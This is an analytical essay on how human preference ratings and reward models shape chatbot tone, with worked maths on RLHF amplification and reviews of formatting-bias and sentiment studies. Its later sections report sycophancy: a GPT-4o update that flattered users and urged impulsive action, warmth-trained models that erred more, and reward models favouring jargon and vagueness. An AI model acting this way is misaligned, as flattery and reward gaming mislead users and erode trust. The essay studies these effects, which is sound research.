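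Hedging needs separate treatment. A hurried parent may be annoyed by an answer that says the dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the medicine, and prefer a single number. On reflection, they would probably want the longer answer because its information helps them avoid a mistake, not because they like cautious language.

Suppose someone writes, "My mother died on Tuesday and I have to tell my children tonight." Two answers give the same good advice about speaking honestly, using plain words and leaving time for questions, but only one begins by saying, "I'm so sorry about your mother."

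When two answers give identical advice, tone can't help a rater find the more accurate one. If the rater chooses the warmer answer, they probably want the warmth itself, and checking the facts would not change their mind.

A preference for warmth can still fail the test of reflection. A person may feel comforted because the words suggest that someone cares. If the comfort disappears when they remember that software wrote the words, the preference would not survive the exposure to facts that Brandt had in mind. Someone else may know that software wrote the words and still find them comforting. A third person may want practical help and find sympathy from a chatbot intrusive.

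Rawls's conditions work badly here because they would exclude the bereaved person's own choice if that person is upset. Rawls designed them for moral judgments, not for deciding what would help one person on one evening. Railton's account is more useful because it depends on what the person would want for their grieving self if they were fully informed. A paid rater who sees the same message may be calm, but has to guess what a stranger in that position needs.

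Tone often matters in both ways at once. A calm answer about a child's fever can suggest competence and also soothe a frightened parent. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people to choose between a calm and a warm version of the same medical answer, after telling half of them that a pharmacist had found both versions equally accurate.

If the calm version won 65% of choices without this information and 55% with it, 10 of the 15 points above an even split would come from raters using tone as evidence of accuracy. The other 5 would come from something else, such as a preference for calm text.

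Participants might still disregard accuracy, as they often did in the study by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, so the test would work better if they had something at stake, such as a payment for following correct advice.

Researchers could test for considered preferences directly by asking participants to choose again a few days later, after learning more about the answers and thinking about what they want from them. A control group would choose again without new information. This group is essential because, about a third of the time, participants who repeated their choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not favour the same answer, even though they had been given no reason to change their minds.

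## What a reward model learns from a preference about tone

A reward model learns from comparisons how often answers in a given tone win, but not why they win or how much people care. Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores can then make it use a modestly preferred tone almost all the time. In a simple model of training, a 64% win rate for upbeat answers raises their share from 30% to over 99%. Real training differs from that model in several ways, but experiments on formatting show similar amplification.

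### From votes to scores

Most reward models use the same Bradley-Terry model as Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, but give a score r to each response instead of each chatbot. The chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

During training, the scores shift until they make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Solving the formula for the difference shows what gap a win rate p produces:

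r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time on Chatbot Arena. If the answers differed only in tone, the reward model would learn to score the very positive ones higher by ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.58. A weak preference for muted text would have a smaller effect. In PRISM, for example, a neutral, formal tone won roughly 54.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of only 0.18.

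### From scores to a trained chatbot

A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would always give the highest-scoring answer. In an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, and the chatbot would give the first answer every time.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train the chatbot to maximise:

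average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero only when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible result. For each answer y, define a target probability:

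target(y) = starting probability(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes:

β × ln Z − β × KL(new model, target)

Training can't change the first term, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so the ideal new model is the target itself. In other words, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. When there are only two kinds of answer, this simplifies to:

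new odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose a chatbot starts out giving upbeat answers 30% of the time and calm ones 70% of the time, with equally good content. The starting odds of an upbeat answer are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. With β = 1, a 64% win rate multiplies those odds by 1.78, which raises the upbeat share to 43%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.78¹⁰, or about 315, which raises the share above 99%.

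The table shows the final share of a tone that starts at 30%.

| Win rate of the tone | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (upbeat) | 43% | 58% | over 99% |
| 54.5% (muted) | 34% | 38% | 72% |
| 51% (any tone) | 31% | 32% | 39% |

A weak preference for muted text can therefore make a chatbot muted most of the time. *ARMOR* (2026) describes β values of 0.1 or less as standard in reinforcement learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. When β is small enough, any advantage in reward matters more than staying close to the starting model.

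The example depends on several assumptions:

- Tone alone explains the win rate. The 64% is a raw figure, so some of it probably reflects length, quality or refusals.
- The reward model has learned the gap exactly, and gives every upbeat answer the same advantage.
- Training reaches the ideal result. Developers often stop earlier, which reduces the shift.
- Rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a β of 0.1 can mean different things in different laboratories.
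- The preference is the same for every prompt.

The last assumption matters most for tone. Suppose upbeat answers win 90% of the time on half of all prompts and 38% on the other half, so the overall average is also 64%. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn both patterns. With β = 0.1, the chatbot would then be upbeat almost always on the first half and almost never on the second. Its tone would be more lopsided than the votes, but it would match what most raters preferred on each half.

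### Tones that no answer shows

Votes between calm answers contain no information about warmth, so a reward model trained only on those votes will score a warm answer by whatever features it happens to share with the calm ones.

The starting model also limits what training can do. Training multiplies probabilities, so it can't produce a tone that the chatbot never uses. With a 64% win rate and β = 0.1, a tone that appears in one answer in 10,000 would rise to only about 3% of answers, while a common tone would rise past 99%. Chatbots rarely express grief or fear, so even raters who liked those emotions might have little effect on how often chatbots express them.

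Xiao and colleagues had two small language models each write two answers per prompt, and one answer often started out far more probable than the other. Differences in length may partly explain the gap, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole text.

### Reasons and correlates

Votes also don't show whether raters chose an answer for its tone or for something that came with it. A reward model can learn to favor the tone in either case, because a feature need not cause a preference for a model to learn it, as Movva and colleagues point out.

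In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the topic is an unlikely explanation. When researchers read the answers, sustainability mostly seemed irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could wrongly extend the penalty to questions where sustainability does matter. Similarly, if most of the warm answers in a dataset are padded replies to factual questions, a reward model might penalise warmth in a reply to someone who is grieving.

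*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests how far reward models and people diverge when one feature of an answer is isolated from those that usually accompany it. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had it rewrite the answers again without the exaggeration, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

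On average, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time, so the models matched people's choices no better than chance.

The vague answers lack specific claims but need not hedge, as in the statement that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". A reward model can therefore favour vague answers and still penalise hedged ones, as Fein and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that vague claims may go unpenalised because they are harder to prove wrong. However, the vagueness test used questions about scientific research, and people probably want more detail in those answers than in casual conversation.

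Jargon is the feature closest to formality. In the exaggerated version of a sentence about blood pressure, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, which is close to the weak preference for muted text in the worked example.

When the researchers isolated jargon, people's preference for it weakened, but the reward models still favoured it much more than people did. This is probably because jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, so raters who want expertise vote for answers that contain jargon. Across all five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

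However, the reward models favoured flattery, the warmest of the five features, no more than people did. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

A reward model that fit the votes perfectly would still reproduce any bias the raters have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour text to which a language model assigns higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. If so, the reward model would learn to favour conventional text, which may or may not be emotionally muted.

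### A few biased pairs

A reward model can also pick up a bias from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4 and removed every answer that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs that were identical except for formatting, with the formatted answer marked as the winner. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

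| Share of biased pairs added | Lists | Bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Biasing about one pair in 700 toward lists was enough to raise their win rate by 20 points. But the added pairs had an unusually strong influence because only formatting could explain their labels and no other pairs contradicted them. Real votes may favor a tone in one pair and reject it in another.

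In the same research, one reward model was trained on a mixture of 700,000 comparisons in which exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of winning answers and 15.9% of losing ones. From this small difference, the model developed a clear preference for calmer punctuation. When two answers differed only in exclamation marks, it picked the version with them just 28.5% of the time.

Other models, by contrast, tended to choose the version with exclamation marks. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, did so 80.5% of the time. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning answers and 15.8% of losing ones. The winners were also about 20% longer, which could explain the gap, since longer answers have more room for exclamation marks.

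Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train chatbots, with β set to 0.1 in one method and starting at 0.01 in another. A chatbot that already tended to use bold text and lists used them even more after training. This happened even with the reward model whose training data had no formatted answers, which still had a slight bias towards bold text.

The effect was strongest when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it was about as biased as a chatbot that had trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and later rounds increased the bias. The researchers attribute this to format being easier to change than content is to improve. Tone is also easy to change, since a chatbot can add an exclamation mark without the medical knowledge it needs to make a correct diagnosis.

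### Votes without intensity

Developers usually discard the strength of each preference, so a mild preference and a strong one count as one vote each.

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of satisfaction from a warm answer, and the other 40% find it so cloying that they lose 3. Warmth wins the vote, but average satisfaction falls:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

The reward model learns a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of warm answers. With β = 0.1, training would raise the share of warm answers from 30% to 96%.

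*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students on low incomes. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

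Standard reward models provably rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters see every pair equally often, an answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the others. With two answers, this is a simple majority vote, but with three or more, the ranking can depend on which other answers are in the set.

For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as warm, calm, curt, and 40% rank them as calm, curt, warm. The warm answer wins 60% of comparisons against each of the other two, for an average of 60%. The calm answer wins 40% against the warm one and 100% against the curt one, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores the calm answer higher than the warm one, although most raters prefer the warm one. Without the curt answer in the dataset, the warm answer would score higher.

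Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do give the right ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Tone is unlikely to meet that condition, because people who find warmth cloying will mark down all the warm answers and none of the calm ones.

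Numerical ratings can recover people's average satisfaction if they report it accurately and use the scale the same way. But an average gives great weight to people with extreme preferences, and the researchers warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

### Remedies and what they assume about tone

Researchers can change what a reward model learns in several ways, but each requires someone to decide whether tone is a bias or part of what makes an answer good. Raters' votes don't show which it is. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare AI answers, notes that the effect of style is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

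#### Controlling for style

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for format, that together predict the vote. During training, they penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or lists. They also tried, more simply, deleting every pair that contained a formatted answer, which removed 57% of the data. The last four columns of the table show accuracy on RewardBench after the researchers removed pairs where formatting could affect the result.

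| Method | Bold wins | Lists win | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Separate format score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

The separate score removed nearly all the bias with little harm to the reward model, while deletion made the model less accurate. Tone would be harder to correct, because software can count bold words but AI labellers often disagree about emotion and confidence. As with the leaderboard's style controls, the correction would also remove any real merit of a sympathetic tone from the quality score.

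#### Counterfactual training pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used GPT-4o to add a given feature to the losing answer in pairs where neither answer had it. Further training on these pairs trains a reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it has the feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured those last two features more than people did, so the training overcorrected.

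By always putting the feature in the losing answer, the designer decides in advance that it deserves no credit. That decision can be difficult for hedging, because on Fein and colleagues' ranking a direct answer should beat a hedged one when both are correct and lose when both are wrong. A designer who always put the hedge in the losing answer would teach the reward model to prefer confident mistakes over hedged ones.

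#### Relabelling

Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. After training on the relabelled votes, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. Relabelling also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaderboard score by 112 points and moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

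Developers who reverse a vote are deciding that the voter was wrong, which is easier to justify when the winning answer explains how to commit a crime than when it is only effusive. To relabel votes about tone, they would need an independent standard. For example, they could check whether an answer's confidence matched the evidence, but there is no obvious standard for warmth.

#### Personalised weights

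If people simply have different tastes, a developer can try to learn each person's. In the 60/40 example, giving each person the tone they prefer raises average satisfaction by 0.6 units compared with giving everyone calm answers, while giving everyone warm answers lowers it by the same amount.

Movva and colleagues tested personalisation on Community Alignment by learning how much each annotator preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, the feature on which annotators differed most. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. With 16 conversations per person, personalising this feature improved the prediction of new choices by up to 1.1% on a standard measure of accuracy. The gain is small, but it comes from only one of the many features that affect votes.

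They chose formatting partly because personalising it carries little risk, whereas personalising political views could create echo chambers. The risk for tone is somewhere in between. Giving someone plain prose seems harmless, but someone who always votes for confident answers might get a chatbot that understates its uncertainty, so developers still have to decide which preferences to follow.

#### Matching the split in votes

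Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that makes a chatbot's answers match the split in people's preferences. If 64% of people preferred an upbeat answer to a calm one, the chatbot would give the upbeat one 64% of the time. In tests, a measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for one model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another.

This prevents a small majority from setting the tone of every answer, but it treats the proportion of votes as the goal. The chatbot would choose a tone at random instead of matching it to what each person wants. In the example with unequal intensities, 60% of the people who hate warmth would get a warm answer.

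#### Modelling disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for reasons the text doesn't show. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where one part of the data rewards helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When they trained on each part separately, differences between the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they combined the parts without labeling them, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two goals.

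They then judged each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. In one version, this reduced the share of trick prompts on which the reward model favoured a harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making it worse at judging helpfulness. But the same approach might make a chatbot more muted, because jokes and effusive sympathy divide people, while few people hate a plain answer. A developer who used it for tone would be deciding that avoiding strong dislike matters more than pleasing people.

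#### Asking about tone separately

Raters could score accuracy, helpfulness and tone separately. Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting biases in a dataset where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the average score decided the winner. They also tested a reward model that explicitly considers several qualities. It was almost neutral about lists, choosing them 50.5% of the time, but it chose bold text 98% of the time. It chose answers with exclamation marks only 34.5% of the time and those with an affirmative tone 28.5% of the time, so separate scores for other qualities did not make it neutral about tone.

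None of these scores measured tone itself. If raters did score it, developers could give it more weight in a reply about a death in the family than in one about a drug dose. They would have to choose those weights themselves, since the ratings would measure only how warm people found an answer.

### Should preferences be the target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not treat satisfying preferences as the goal. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and may find some options impossible to rank on a single scale. Preferences also change, sometimes because people adapt to an environment that is bad for them. Someone who gets used to constant praise from a chatbot might come to want it, and training on that person's votes would then reinforce the habit.

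Raters may also be answering a different question from the one developers care about. In one example, users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories. Their answer may be a good guide to what they would enjoy, but not to whether the chatbot should write them, all things considered.

Lambert raises a related mathematical problem. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences follow certain rules. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. Raters' expressed preferences often break these rules because they drift over time and depend on how a question is framed.

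Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be that of a good assistant, who admits ignorance, respects people's values and does not manipulate them. They think existing training already works partly this way. A rater who picks the more helpful answer is applying a standard of helpfulness, so the choice is evidence about that standard and is not itself the goal.

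On this view, a chatbot should say "probably" when the evidence is uncertain, even if hedged answers lose votes. Votes for warm answers could help show what a good bedside manner sounds like, without implying that more warmth is always better.

The same paper partly defends preferences. It acknowledges that a single score can work in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as correctness against wordiness in maths homework. The tone of a reply to a routine question may be another such case.

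Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which supporters use to justify combining everyone's preferences. Suppose that people and the AI system all follow the standard rules of rational choice, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's individual satisfaction. The researchers reject some of these assumptions, especially that everyone's satisfaction fits on one comparable scale.

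Even if the theorem's assumptions hold, it supports giving people what they want only when we measure how much they want it, so it doesn't justify training on vote counts. In the earlier example, the sum with equal weights is negative, so Harsanyi's rule would reject the warm answers even though they win 60% of the vote.

A better defence of users' votes is that they can expose a rule about tone that its writers like and everyone else finds cold. A company's idea of a professional tone may reflect the habits of its staff. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that the people affected should agree on a standard for tone, but negotiating one also requires knowing what people want.

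This defence is stronger for warmth than for hedging. Developers can test a rule about hedging by checking whether answers that say "probably" are wrong more often than answers that don't. A rule about how much sympathy to offer has no such test, and the best evidence for it may be what people still want after they have had time to think.

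## Whether raters are the reason AI models sound muted

None of the available studies shows that raters teach AI models to write flat, unemotional text. One experiment found that summaries became more neutral after training on preferences, but it didn't measure whether raters preferred the more neutral summaries. In the best-documented case of a developer giving users' approval more weight, the chatbot became more effusive. Developers also set a chatbot's tone in several ways that don't involve raters.

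### Flatter summaries after training

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They compared the models' summaries before and after preference training, using only source texts with a clearly positive or negative tone.

The researchers used a classifier to score the sentiment of each summary, then calculated how much the scores varied across all the summaries. They treat a fall in this "sentiment variance" as a sign that the text is becoming neutral. They checked the quality of the summaries with ROUGE-L, a standard measure of content overlap.

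The table shows the results for reinforcement learning and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a reward model. In both methods, a higher β should keep the model closer to its starting point. The percentages come from the published variances.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from start | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
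| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |

Krasitskii and colleagues summarise the drop under reinforcement learning as 30 to 40%. The drop is outside that range in each of the three settings, although the average is 40%.

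Variance also falls when every summary has the same strong emotion, so lower variance doesn't have to mean more neutral text. In the earlier example, training raised the share of upbeat answers from 30% to 99%. If upbeat answers score 1 and calm ones score 0, that change reduces the variance by about 95%.

A small human check supports the researchers' interpretation. Three annotators rated 50 pairs of summaries for expressiveness, with lower scores for more neutral text. The starting model's summaries averaged 3.4, and those written after reinforcement learning averaged 2.1. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well.

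But nobody asked the annotators which summary they preferred. The paper also doesn't identify who made the choices that trained the reward model, so it can't show that the flatter tone reflects anyone's preferences. Even if raters preferred the flatter summaries, they might not want the same tone from a chatbot. Someone who writes a sad post may want sympathy from a chatbot, even if people reading a summary of the post want the facts.

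The researchers also report that the effect was stronger in languages with complex word endings, such as Finnish and Hungarian. Their figures don't establish this, because the paper doesn't give each language's variance before training. After training, variance was 0.163 in Finnish, 0.175 in Hungarian and 0.121 in English.

### Does the KL penalty explain the drop?

Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the KL penalty, which they argue suppresses rare and emotional words.

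In theory, the penalty should protect those words, because it depends on how much a word's probability has changed since the start, not on how rare the word is. If the starting model uses "heartbreaking" in 2% of summaries and the reward pushes that down to 0.5%, the penalty favours moving back towards 2%. It can stop an emotional word from becoming more common, but it gives the model no reason to use the word less than before.

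A stronger penalty should therefore keep the variance close to its starting value of 0.210. Instead, the models trained with the strongest penalty seem to have changed most. The variance fell to 0.073 under that penalty, and the overlap score also moved further from its starting value as β rose. DPO produced the same pattern on both measures.

The paper does not explain this. The researchers may have set or labelled β incorrectly. If the labels were reversed, the results would fit the theory and suggest that the reward flattened the summaries while the penalty limited that effect. That would make raters a more plausible cause, but the reversal is only a guess.

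The researchers' other main evidence is that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the "negative attribution" on emotional words. An attribution is an estimate of how much one part of training raises or lowers a word's probability. The published figures are:

| Part of training | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Clipping (a limit on the size of each update) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

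Each row adds up to 1, while the negative column adds up to 2.15, so the 82% appears to be the share of the penalty's own attributions that are negative. It doesn't measure how large those attributions are. Suppose the penalty's attributions add up to 1 unit and the reward model's to 10. The penalty would then contribute 0.82 units of suppression and the reward model 5.8, so the penalty would account for only 12% of the combined suppression.

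The researchers also tried weakening the penalty on emotional words. With β at 0.10, weakening it by 30% raised variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and weakening it by 50% raised it to 0.167. This is the best evidence for their explanation. It is also evidence against blaming raters, because a weaker penalty gives the reward model more influence over those words. If the reward model penalized emotion, the summaries should have become even flatter.

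These results are hard to reconcile. Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may also contribute, since weakening the penalty restored only part of the lost variance.

They also suggest that neutral words are a "low-risk" choice when raters disagree. But standard training maximises the average reward and does not penalise risk. If half of raters prefer an emotional summary and half prefer a neutral one, the two get the same score, so training favours neither. It would favour neutral text only if raters preferred it more often than emotional text, or if developers penalised answers that divide raters.

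### The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

Two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick show how much tone can vary between one developer's models. Meta released one version to the public on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, visitors to Chatbot Arena were voting on an experimental version that behaved differently.

Arena later published some of the experimental version's answers. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had their AI labeller compare the two sets of answers. Strength here measures how consistently the experimental version shows more of a trait than the public one, and isn't based on votes.

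| Trait | Strength in the Arena version |
|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.95 means the labeller found the Arena version more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs. The gap in hedging was much smaller, with a strength of −0.03 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty.

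If Meta designed the Arena version to win votes, its staff apparently expected visitors to reward enthusiasm. That fits Arena's finding that very positive answers usually beat neutral ones. But the comparison is better evidence of what a developer thought would win than of what visitors liked. The Arena version was longer and used more formatting in nearly every pair, so we can't tell from its votes how much the enthusiasm helped.

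### GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot at the time, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

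The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI sided with the users, then concluded that this was a mistake.

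The two groups were judging different things. Users reacted to answers in their own conversations, while the testers were experienced staff who knew OpenAI's written principles for its models. A chatbot trained to please the testers might well have been more restrained, so the preferences a developer finds depend on which raters it asks.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guesses that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. She compares this to New Coke, a sweeter recipe that did well in taste tests in the 1980s but angered many customers when it replaced the original. If she is right, single votes exaggerate how much warmth people want over weeks of use.

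This episode is strong evidence against the idea that users' ratings always push chatbots towards muted text. It is weaker evidence about emotion specifically, because a chatbot can agree with everything in a calm tone, and because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory.

A few months later, users complained about the opposite problem. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* describes how users accustomed to GPT-4o found its successor, GPT-5, cold and its answers short. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's return just over a day after saying it would retire its older models.

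OpenAI also made GPT-5 less formal. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would say things like "good question" more often, and that the company found no increase in flattery in internal tests. In November 2025, the company replaced GPT-5 with a model that OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) calls "warmer by default".

The complaints show that a model with a restrained tone can be released even though many users dislike it. They don't show what most users wanted, because contented users rarely write in. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. But newer models had become warmer by then and let users adjust the tone, so the low figure doesn't mean that few people want warmth.

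People who called GPT-5 cold may also have been comparing it with GPT-4o rather than with neutral prose. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has spilled coffee before a meeting, and GPT-5 replies, "I'm really sorry that happened", before offering advice.

OpenAI has adjusted its models' tone in both directions. *Model Release Notes* describes a change on 22 January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, another update made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, had fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI attributes these changes to feedback from users, who were apparently annoyed by both unnecessary hedging and excessive certainty.

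### Other ways developers set tone

Even a lab that collects millions of votes makes many decisions about tone that do not depend on them.

- Written specifications: OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and the release notes record that a September 2025 revision expanded its guidance on default personality. Developers can use such a document to write training examples, instruct raters or score answers.
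- Standing instructions: A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI labelled the January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 a system prompt update, so the company could alter the tone without retraining the model.
- Example answers: Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains its models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If those examples are calm, the chatbot starts out calm.
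- AI feedback: Anthropic gave Claude 3 "character training" to encourage traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness. Willison (2024) quotes the company's description of the method, in which Claude writes several responses and ranks them by how well they fit its intended character. Those rankings then train a preference model. People choose and adjust the traits, but nobody votes on the responses. AI judges can also bring tastes of their own, as GPT-4-Turbo did with formal language.
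- Data filtering: The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes developers removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from training data.
- Safety training: In October 2025, OpenAI worked with mental health experts to improve how GPT-5 responds to people in distress. It wanted the model to calm conversations down while still sounding supportive. Later that month, it added guidance to the Model Spec that discourages language which could make users emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

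Votes can still have an indirect influence. If a developer trains a new chatbot on example answers written by an older one, the new chatbot may pick up a tone that the older one learned from raters. Staff may also revise a specification because users complained.

Some of AI models' habits are accidents of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. It notes that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour, and Findeis and colleagues attribute the goblins to flawed personality training. A flat tone could likewise have arisen without raters preferring it.

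### Warm and cold example answers

Training on example answers alone can change a chatbot's tone a great deal. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from conversations that users had shared and instructed GPT-4o to make each one sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites.

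After two passes through the data, all five models wrote much more warmly, and human raters confirmed the difference. This training uses no pairwise comparisons and no reward model. Developers could make a chatbot muted in the same way.

The warm models also made more mistakes. Across tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but the average gap was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

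To check whether retraining of any kind would cause errors, the researchers trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

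These results give developers a reason to choose a calmer style even if users prefer a warmer one. They also suggest that raters who trust calm answers more may sometimes be right to do so. But the comparison is between versions of a model, so it doesn't show that the calmer of two answers from an ordinary chatbot is more likely to be correct. The warm and cold rewrites may also differ in more than warmth.

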